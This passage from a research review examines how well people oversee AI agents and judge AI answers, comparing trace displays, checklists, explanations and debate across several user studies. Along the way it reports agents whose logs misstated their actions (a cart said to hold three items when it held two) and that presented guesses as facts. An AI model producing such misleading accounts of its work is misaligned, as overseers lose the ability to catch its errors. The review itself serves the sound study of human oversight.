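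Low false trust can also be misleading. A manager who approves only one of 20 refunds, which happens to be valid, has a false trust of zero but has rejected nine other valid claims. Palod and colleagues report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately for this reason. Studies also need far more than 20 judgements. With ten valid and ten invalid refunds and the acceptance rates above, the standard error of discrimination is 0.2, so chance alone could easily produce a value of 0.2 or 0.6.

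A user may also accept an output because it matches what they already thought. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore computes both acceptance rates only for cases where the person's initial decision differed from the AI's. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) similarly measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when the AI is right, and how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. These measures require people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. That is practical for a diagnosis but less so for a long agent run, where the user may have no opinion until the work is done.

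### Explaining charts to people who can't read them

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) measured only perception. Many of the charts researchers use to explain models, such as plots of SHAP scores, are hard for other people to read. Truss and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write a text to accompany each of seven charts. The charts explained predictions about topics such as credit risk, bike rentals and faulty circuit boards, and none involved an agent.

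Each of 128 participants saw all seven charts with the text and without it, in two sets whose order was randomized. After each chart, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust by 0.26 points, from 3.76 to 4.01. However, about a quarter of participants reported lower understanding with the text.

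The increase in understanding ratings seems reliable. It appeared for all seven charts, and it was just as large when Truss and colleagues analyzed only the first set that each person saw. The increase in trust is less certain. It was 0.10 points in the first sets alone, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.32. The evidence for it therefore depends on people rating the same charts in both conditions, which let them see that one version offered more than the other.

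The time people spent is a further reason for caution. The text for the circuit board is about 200 words long, and the median time on that page was 14.8 seconds, including entering the ratings. Reading it all in that time would require more than three times normal reading speed, so most people probably skimmed. Yet perceived understanding rose by 0.53 points for this chart, more than for any other. Some of that increase may have come from the reassurance of seeing an orderly explanation rather than from its content.

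These results don't show that participants understood the models better, because no question had a right answer. They also don't show that the extra trust was deserved or that anyone would have made a better decision. The rise in understanding ratings statistically accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust, but participants gave both ratings at the same time, and a good general impression could have raised both.

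Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have produced either real understanding or an illusion of it, and they recommend adding comprehension checks, tests of error detection and measures of reliance. Giving some people an equally fluent text that misreads the chart could help separate the two possibilities. If their ratings rose just as much, the ratings would be very weak evidence of understanding.

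### What builders mean by transparency

A rating scale also depends on people having the same idea of what they are rating. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) found that even people who do similar work at the same company mean different things by "transparency". They interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built systems of cooperating LLM agents and used them in their daily work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software development, and five had other roles, such as product management or design.

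The interviews were scheduled for an hour each and produced nine hours of recordings. Participants described systems they had built, how they used them and what transparency meant to them. The researchers used thematic analysis, a method that groups coded passages into broader themes. Three of the researchers discussed and revised the codes over seven weeks and ended with 89. Only one question asked directly about transparency, but participants kept bringing up the topic when they talked about other things.

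| Audience | What transparency meant | Examples from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Seeing inside the system | Logs of what each agent knew and did; open code that others can rerun |
| Users | Knowing the system's limits and having grounds to trust it | A list of things it can't do; a short summary; a view of the agents' messages as a group chat |
| Auditors and regulators | Being able to account for a result | Records of the data used; documents describing a model's training and known biases |

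These needs can conflict. A log that helps a developer find a fault may overwhelm a customer, and a summary that suits the customer may leave out what an auditor needs. Builders also disagreed about whose needs should come first. One thought it was too early to design transparency for ordinary users and wanted tools for developers. Another worried mainly that users could not tell what a system's limits were. If a survey asked all 13 how transparent an agent was, the average would combine answers to several different questions.

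The "catch-22" in the title comes from one participant. Businesses need transparency before they can trust these systems enough to depend on them, but early customers mostly want proof that a system works at all. People therefore tend to demand transparency late, once they already rely on the system. Another participant said that developers usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late to explain an earlier action, such as last week's refund, because nobody kept a log of it.

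The table's row for users mostly describes what builders believe users want, because Naik and colleagues interviewed no customers or other outsiders. Some of the themes also rest on what one or two people said. The study shows that these meanings exist, but not how common they are or whether any of the proposed features would help someone find an error.

### Interviews and think-aloud studies

In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work on a task. This can reveal differences that don't show up in their scores. For example, two managers might both miss the mistake in the kettle run. One never opens the delivery record, while the other reads the courier's note aloud, says that crushed corners are common, and moves on. A more prominent note would probably help only the first manager. The second needs to know that the customer had two parcels and only one had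 a crushed corner.

Baer and colleagues suggest think-aloud studies or follow-up interviews to find out what participants who predicted well had learned, since a single written question could not show this. *ReTrace* interviews participants after they answer questions about a trace. Interviews can also reveal needs that rating scales miss because the researchers had not thought of them.

Users' accounts of their own thinking are self-reports, which Nisbett and Wilson found can be unreliable. Speaking aloud may also make users slower and more careful than they would be at work. An interviewer can ask users what they noticed, but a task is needed to test whether they noticed the right thing.

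These methods take a lot of time per participant, so samples are small. Even a random sample of 13 users would have about a one-in-four chance of missing a view held by 10% of users. The 13 builders were far from a random sample, because people who build agents know what a tool call is and where to look for a log. A display that seems clear to them could confuse a shop's customer.

Researchers usually code the answers themselves, knowing what they hope to find. Naik and colleagues discussed their codes at length but reported no measure of agreement. In Baer and colleagues' study, two coders independently sorted the 200 descriptions of the AI's rule and agreed on 86.5% of them (κ = 0.75). However, Baer and colleagues note that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct without showing full understanding.

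Truss and colleagues used a cruder method for their one open question, which asked whether the texts had changed participants' understanding or trust. They searched the replies for keywords and found that 66% mentioned understanding or clarity. Their search would count "I did not understand it" as a mention, and the word "understanding" was already in the question. A better check would have independent coders read the replies without knowing which explanation each person had seen.

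## How well people check an agent's work from its trace

Someone checking a finished agent run has far more to read than someone judging one chart or one moment of a video game. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people cope with this, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files, and the researchers redesigned its display between studies.

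### Small errors in a long trace

The standard Magentic-UI trace lists the planned steps, describes every action, summarises groups of actions and links to screenshots. Users can also edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve or reject irreversible actions.

Participants in the first study ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The researchers chose tasks the agent sometimes failed. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the agent got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations wrong.

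The most common problem in the aquarium task was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. This happened in six attempts. Only three of the six users noticed, and they didn't reach the right answer either. So some of the ten wrong results involved problems that users noticed but couldn't get the agent to resolve.

The researchers were also lenient, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else. For example, the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

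In the failed pizza order, the trace itself was wrong. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the log recorded three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. The participant believed the log. Reading it more closely would not have revealed the error; as with the flight booking in Anthropic's guide, someone had to check the outcome.

Most participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive. Eight of the twelve wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, so they would come back to a trace they had not followed. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. The final answer alone would not reveal that a ticket price was estimated, because an estimate looks like any other price. One participant noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

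Showing users less can also lead them to miss what an agent did. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a participant who had not switched on previews of the agent's actions did not notice that it had put four croissants in a shopping cart. Yet participants in the same study struggled to follow the web page and the agent's reasoning at the same time.

### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

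Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand for their second study. The last column of the table below shows what each might contain for the kettle run.

| Display | What it shows | Kettle run (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order, joined by arrows | Find orders → read policy → check delivery date → refund £65 |
| Citation | A short written justification, with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots | "The kettle arrived six days ago, within the 30-day limit, so a full refund was due" |
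| Specification | A checklist of what a correct result requires, and a list of the agent's assumptions | Delivered within 30 days: yes. Assumption: the damaged kettle is the latest order |

All three displays opened screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full trace stayed available. For the kettle run, only the specification shows the mistake directly.

Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and come back after it had finished. They judged whether the agent's answer was correct, or could say they had too little information to tell. The researchers counted that reply as correct for some tasks.

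| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Mean time per task | Times participants consulted the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 s | 4 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 s | 2 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 s | 8 |

People did best with the specification, but the comparison is weak. Each display had its own tasks, with only two wrong answers among them, so one unusually hard task could explain the whole difference. People also spent about a third longer with the specification and opened the full trace more often, which may have helped as much as the checklist did.

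On average, participants preferred the specification most and the full Magentic-UI trace least, but they ranked the full trace first for how well it would support checking the agent's work. Individual rankings varied a great deal.

### Accepting an answer because the process looks reasonable

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that the steps "seem logical", and another said they might have followed a similar process. Comparing the agent's steps with one's own can show whether the plan is sensible, but not whether the agent carried out each step properly. For example, a box labelled "check delivery date" looks the same whether the agent checked the right parcel or the wrong one.

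This could explain why the flowchart had the lowest score on wrong answers. One participant said the flowchart would reveal an error only if a step rested on a wrong overall assumption. Other participants trusted an answer because the display included evidence for it, much as people in earlier studies were satisfied with placebic explanations, which give no real information. When several screenshots supported one claim, some people did not open them all.

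But people also need to see the process. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. Participants had trouble relating a fact to the rest of the run when they couldn't see the order of events. One complained that the specification broke up the context. Another found the citation display hard to check because it could reverse the order of steps, and an early error would make everything after it unreliable.

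These results leave designers with a trade-off between completeness and ease of reading. A full trace contains the details that reveal an error, but few people will read it all. A summary of the process is quick to read but can omit the detail that went wrong. A checklist of outcomes directs readers to what matters, though they may not know how the agent arrived at each item.

### A checklist linked to the full trace

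The third study tested a display meant to resolve this conflict. The display kept the full trace and added a list of requirements and assumptions. Clicking an item took the reader to the matching passage and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5, then a leading model. The table gives effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The researchers treated 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

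| Measure | Standard display | New display | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence in all judgements (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

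The four-point rise in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from finding more errors. The reported averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but also rejected two right answers with the standard display and none with the new one. The interval includes both a moderate loss of accuracy and a large gain, so the study can't rule out an effect in either direction.

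People found errors faster with the new display, but the interval for that difference also includes zero. The only effect in the table whose interval excludes zero, barely, is the rise in confidence in wrongly accepted answers. That effect is based on 11 judgements per display, and with this many comparisons one such result could arise by chance.

With the standard display, people were surer of the right answers they accepted than of the wrong ones, but with the new display they were about equally sure of both. If this pattern is real, a manager who rechecked only the approvals that staff felt unsure about would catch fewer mistakes with the new display.

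Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly to blame. The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. For the kettle run, such a list might show a tick beside "refund the damaged item". Participants also tended to check the parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

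Several features of the study limit how far the results apply. All the participants worked for one large technology firm and had some experience with agents. The researchers made the highlights and checklists by hand, and an automatic version would make mistakes of its own. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, though some said they would not make that effort in everyday use. This may have narrowed the difference in their performance between the two displays.

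### What the agent assumed and what it failed to find

Participants in the second and third studies valued the list of assumptions, partly because it pointed to other choices the agent could have made. Magentic-UI's assumptions could depend on how a website was built. For a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State. For the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box to get the resident price, it consistently assumed that they did not, though both calculations would look reasonable in a flowchart.

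Whether an assumption is an error can depend on the user. Of three participants who noticed that aquarium prices changed from day to day, one wanted a calculation based on the average price, one on the highest and one on weekend prices. People also changed their minds during a task or settled for less than they had asked for. One received five of the six tuna recipes and decided that this was probably good enough. A checklist written before the run can't anticipate all of this, and an agent that asked about every small choice would be tiresome to use. Listing the assumptions afterwards lets the user correct those that matter.

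People also wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found. "The aquarium has no youth price" and "I could not find the youth price" lead to different calculations, but the final answer may contain only a number. One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two displays gave an impression of confidence. The final design therefore had separate symbols for unknown and contradicted requirements.

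Even so, a reader can't easily judge whether a search was complete. One participant said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the agent had searched thoroughly. In the third study, every participant thought the agent had not searched thoroughly on at least one task. Two worried that something was missing when the list of assumptions was short or empty. A system that listed assumptions automatically could include only the ones it identified, and the kettle agent treated its guess about the latest order as a fact.

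### Displays that improved performance

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tried to shorten the trace without replacing it with a summary. Two researchers reviewed 96 web-agent runs and marked the steps needed to verify the answer. The runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which 3.1 were needed. The others were mostly failed attempts, abandoned searches, and routine navigation such as loading a homepage or scrolling.

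The HANSEL system uses a language model to pick out the pages an agent's answer is based on. It then reopens them as live web pages in the state the agent saw, with the same search terms and filters, and highlights the relevant parts. In one run, a user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in nearby Highland Park. With HANSEL, the user can see the wrong place name on the page, change it and get the right results without starting again.

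Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four and a standard display with links to the source pages for the other four. Both included the step-by-step trace. Participants had to submit the correct answer, so they had to fix any error they found.

| | Standard display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers submitted | 42 of 56 (75%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |
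| Mean time for correct answers | 168 s | 130 s |
| Typical effort rating for correct answers (1–7) | 4.4 | 2.9 |

The savings in time and effort are statistically significant, but the difference in correct answers is only four trials, which chance could easily produce. HANSEL also missed about 14% of the pages that the researchers had marked as necessary. Readers who trust the selection might overlook those pages. And because HANSEL selects only from pages the agent visited, it can't show a page that the agent should have visited but didn't.

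*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram and marks failed steps in red. The tool uses recorded actions because developers interviewed for the study did not trust agents' summaries of their own work. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real runs, five with the diagram and five with an ordinary terminal log. They got 95% right with the diagram, taking an average of 44 seconds per question, and 76% right with the log, taking an average of 100 seconds.

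The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error occurred, or what had caused it. The results are good evidence that a diagram helps people navigate a trace, at least when they know what to look for. But a user checking a finished answer isn't given a question that reveals there is an error. The diagram might not help with the kettle run, because every tool worked, so no step would be red.

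Red marks can also draw attention to harmless failures. In one case Yan and colleagues describe, a user found three failed steps in a run. One failed because of a temporary limit on web searches, which had no effect because later searches worked. The other two mattered, and both happened because the agent lacked a tool for writing files.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports even larger gains. Ten technical and ten non-technical participants studied failed runs in three formats: the raw trace, the trace with an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and a structured report with a diagram, a written explanation of the cause and suggested fixes.

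| Root cause identified | Raw trace | With a general explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical participants | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical participants | 18% | 52% | 76% |

The structured report stated the cause, so participants could score well by repeating it. Joshi's classifier assigned the wrong type to about six of the 32 failures, and a reader who trusted the report in those cases could repeat the mistake. The paper's figures also conflict, since its text puts planning failures at 44% of the total while its table lists one in 32. The size of the gains is therefore uncertain. Some gain is plausible, and it would fit a smaller study of eight people in which *XAgen*, a tool that combines a visual log with automatic error detection, made failures easier to locate.

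The largest improvements came in studies where people either knew that a run had failed or had a specific question to answer. When people had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong, better displays saved time but did not clearly improve accuracy. The agents, tasks and participants also differed between these studies, so the type of question may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

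### Where checking breaks down

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people miss errors. Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, and mostly checked code rather than a trace. The study did not compare displays. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

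Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings of what each person did to find where checking failed.

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Silent defects in the agent's code | 71 |
| Participant did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
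| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop is between the cases in which people did any checking and those in which they checked something relevant. In 23 cases, people only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In one task, the code ignored refunds when calculating a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

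A clearer trace might help people recognise evidence once they have it, but only five cases failed at that stage. Many more failed because the participant never worked out what could be wrong. A list of requirements or assumptions could help people work that out, as long as it includes the one the agent got wrong.

After three tasks, participants got feedback on how well their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Their confidence hardly changed and remained a poor guide to whether they had missed something.

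The benefit of seeing the agent fail may not last long. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the supplied tests had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. The overall success rate depends heavily on which defects were chosen, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

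Participants also took longer when they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes per task compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time would have gone into fixing the code rather than checking it, but people who use an agent to save time may be unwilling to spend that long.

### How closely people follow an agent at work

Outside the laboratory, few people seem to review whole runs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rough judgement. It also cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, in which the method affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them.

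*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to allow an agent to do, found that displayed reasoning helps with oversight only if people can keep up with it and understand it. One participant said that following an agent too closely turns the user into "more of a maintainer of AI". How closely participants watched depended on the task and the situation. One participant had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

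Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that builders make it easier to connect a result to the work behind it and choose what to show according to the task and the user. It also holds the organisations that deploy agents partly responsible, because they determine whether people have the time and authority to act on what they find. In the kettle shop, a short display could put the two orders, the courier's note and the agent's assumption side by side, but the manager would still need time to read it and the authority to stop the refund.

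## Which explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

In most of the display studies, participants could open web pages, run code or redo the task themselves. The customer with the cracked kettle can't do any of these, and neither can someone who asks a model a question beyond their own knowledge. They have only the answer and any text that comes with it. Bansal and colleagues (2021), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether it was right or wrong. A language model can now give its reasoning, a summary, a defence of its answer or a case against it, and these may have different effects.

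### Eight exam problems and no way to check

Palod and colleagues compared these kinds of explanation in an experiment on false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Participants judged single answers to exam problems, not agent runs, and saw no tool calls, observations or outcomes, so the results may not carry over to someone reading an agent's trace.

The problems came from JEE Advanced, a mathematics, physics and chemistry exam for admission to India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who would know the vocabulary but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random. The study gave participants no way to check the answers, but the researchers couldn't rule out outside help.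 Each correct judgement earned a $0.25 bonus.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- the full reasoning text that R1 wrote before answering
- a summary of that text
- a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not

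Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations. For the one-sided version, it was told to explain why the answer was correct, so it defended wrong answers too.

In one problem, R1 correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The two-sided explanation gave a sound derivation, then listed mistakes that someone might make, such as a sign error that would turn the −2 into +2. A reader who could follow the mathematics would see that none of these mistakes applied to R1's answer, but other readers might not.

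### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 60.5% | 41.9% |
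| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The difference column shows discrimination, which is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was just as good with the full reasoning text as with two-sided explanations, and the other two kinds of explanation also did better than the answer alone. These results do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only two-sided explanations genuinely improve discrimination.

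They also describe two-sided explanations as the only kind that led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, but in the table, summaries did this too. They report that reasoning text and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation, although the table shows that false trust was highest with no explanation.

People accepted wrong answers less often with two-sided explanations (47% of the time) than with the answer alone (54%). With the full reasoning text, they accepted about as many wrong answers as they did without it, but many more right ones. People therefore told right answers from wrong ones equally well with either kind of explanation, but they were more inclined to accept an answer when they read the full reasoning text.

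An appendix reports significance tests comparing two-sided explanations with each of the other conditions. People judged answers significantly more accurately with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), but not significantly more accurately than with the reasoning text (p = 0.93). They accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017), but not significantly fewer than with the answer alone (p = 0.16) or the reasoning text (p = 0.14). The reduction in accepted wrong answers, which distinguishes two-sided explanations from the other conditions, is therefore uncertain.

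Even the significant results are fragile. In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, the gain in accuracy over the answer alone is 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The appendix contains 15 tests of this kind and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. If the judgements are treated as independent, the gap between any two values in the difference column has a standard error of about ten points, so a repeat of the study could easily rank the four explanations differently.

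Participants also said whether they could solve each problem. When they said they couldn't, they judged 47% of answers correctly with no explanation and 51% to 59% with one. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they did best with no explanation (80%) and worst with a two-sided one (61.5%). Perhaps some people began to doubt what they knew after reading arguments against a right answer. But the paper doesn't report counts for these groups, and the 61.5% may come from as few as 13 judgements.

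### The price of hearing both sides

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar trade-off earlier with two-sided explanations. Participants judged whether claims based on Wikipedia were true; half of them were false. Each condition had 16 people, who judged 20 claims each. The table shows their accuracy separately for claims where ChatGPT's ordinary, one-sided explanation reached the right verdict and claims where it reached the wrong one.

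| What people saw with the claim | ChatGPT's verdict was right | ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |

A two-sided explanation protected people when ChatGPT was wrong, but it cost them accuracy when ChatGPT was right. Which kind is better overall depends on q, the share of claims that ChatGPT gets right. The two are equal when

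87q + 35(1 − q) = 73q + 56(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.6. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so one-sided explanations came out ahead on average despite doing much more harm when they were wrong. Two-sided explanations were no better than the Wikipedia passages in either column, though the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

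The same reasoning applies to the exam problems, where half the answers were wrong. Suppose instead that 900 of 1,000 answers are right and that people accept answers at the rates in the first table. With two-sided explanations, they would accept about 7 fewer wrong answers than with the full reasoning text, but also about 66 fewer right ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might be true of a medical dose, but probably not of a £65 refund. The acceptance rates might also change if people knew that the AI was usually right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) investigates one way to reject fewer right answers, which is to present counter-arguments only when a user's trust is high.

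Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. In 42% of cases, they had chosen the side whose argument seemed stronger. This can fail when the model invents facts. For the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated that he was third, while its opposing argument correctly put him fifth. A reader who doesn't follow baseball has little basis for choosing between them. In another 27% of cases, both arguments pointed to the same verdict because ChatGPT had failed to make a case for the other one, and people accepted that verdict. A better model might argue more convincingly for false claims, which would remove this clue.

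Arguments for and against can also come from two models in a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known science and technology, each in three turns of up to 100 words. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). When a single AI argued for one statement, sometimes the false one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

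The debate group had more room to improve, since it began ten points lower. The final scores are only nine points apart, which could be due to chance with roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other. The rise after the debate is still evidence that reading both sides can correct a mistaken belief. People who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, but those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. The linked checklist in Magentic-UI, by contrast, seemed to make people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

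### Perceived helpfulness and accuracy

After judging each exam answer, Palod and colleagues' participants stated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it.

| | Rated helpful | Accuracy when rated helpful | Accuracy when rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72% | 64% | 51% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64% | 57% | 58% |
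| Full reasoning text | 57% | 56% | 67% |

People most often found one-sided explanations helpful, which DeepSeek-V3 wrote without access to R1's reasoning. They least often found the reasoning text helpful, although their judgements were at least as accurate with it as with anything else. When they found the reasoning text helpful, they judged less accurately than when they didn't.

The paper's percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts behind that last result.

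| Full reasoning text | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Rated unhelpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

People who found the text helpful accepted nearly every answer, and their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers differed by about 4 points. The difference was 30 points among people who didn't find it helpful.

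Palod and colleagues suggest that the more an explanation convinces people, the worse they become at catching errors. But this is a correlation, because the researchers did not control who found a text helpful, and it could have other causes. Participants rated how helpful the text was after giving their verdict, so noticing a mistake in the reasoning could have led them to reject the answer and then rate the text as unhelpful. People who knew more mathematics might also have been both harder to please and better at spotting mistakes. Finally, the texts differed, and muddled ones may have been both hard to follow and easy to recognise as wrong.

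Chance could also explain the gap between 56% and 67%, since a gap at least that large would arise about one time in nine if helpfulness and accuracy were unrelated. The pattern also reverses for one-sided and two-sided explanations, where people judged more accurately when they felt helped. There is no sign here that explanations people like generally make them less careful.

A better test varies how convincing a text sounds while keeping its content the same. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this with 800 people, each of whom read one piece of reasoning about a moral situation shown in a picture. The researchers planted errors in some of the texts and varied the tone at random. Compared with a neutral tone, phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40%, but barely changed how much people agreed with the verdict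 or trusted the system. The estimate includes texts with no planted error, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

| Text | Readers who reported an error | Mean trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 16% | 3.23 |
| Missing step or premise | 39% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.22 |

Readers missed most omissions, even though a question had just asked them to look for errors. An account of the kettle refund that left out the courier's note would have such an omission. Trust correlated strongly with agreeing with the verdict (r = 0.82) and negatively with reporting an error (r = −0.45). Park and colleagues think this suggests that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less. That may be so, but finding an error is also a good reason to trust the system less, so sensible readers would produce a negative correlation too.

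### Reasoning text that trains models well but reads badly

The low ratings for R1's reasoning text fit an earlier study from the same research group. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether the reasoning that best trains a model is also easy for people to read. They trained four small models to answer questions about which events in a person's life overlapped in time. The training examples contained R1's reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation based on it, or a short correct derivation assembled by a program. Training on R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, while the program's derivations were among the least effective.

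The researchers then showed each kind of text to a different group of 25 people. Everyone saw the same five questions and rated the text from 1 to 5.

| Rating | R1's reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Program's derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
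| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's text scored worst on every measure of readability, and those differences were statistically significant. It also frustrated people most. Its score for mental demand was more than 1.7 points above those for summaries and explanations, yet neither difference was significant (p = 0.055 and 0.21). A gap that large on a five-point scale should be easy to detect with 25 people per group, so the scores or the tests may contain a mistake.

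Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should write separate explanations for users instead of showing them this text. Their ratings support that if the aim is to make reading comfortable. But they didn't ask anyone to tell right answers from wrong ones, and in the exam study people did that at least as well with R1's text as with the tidier alternatives. Some of the low ratings are probably due to length, because R1 tends to write at length and the summaries were limited to 100 words.

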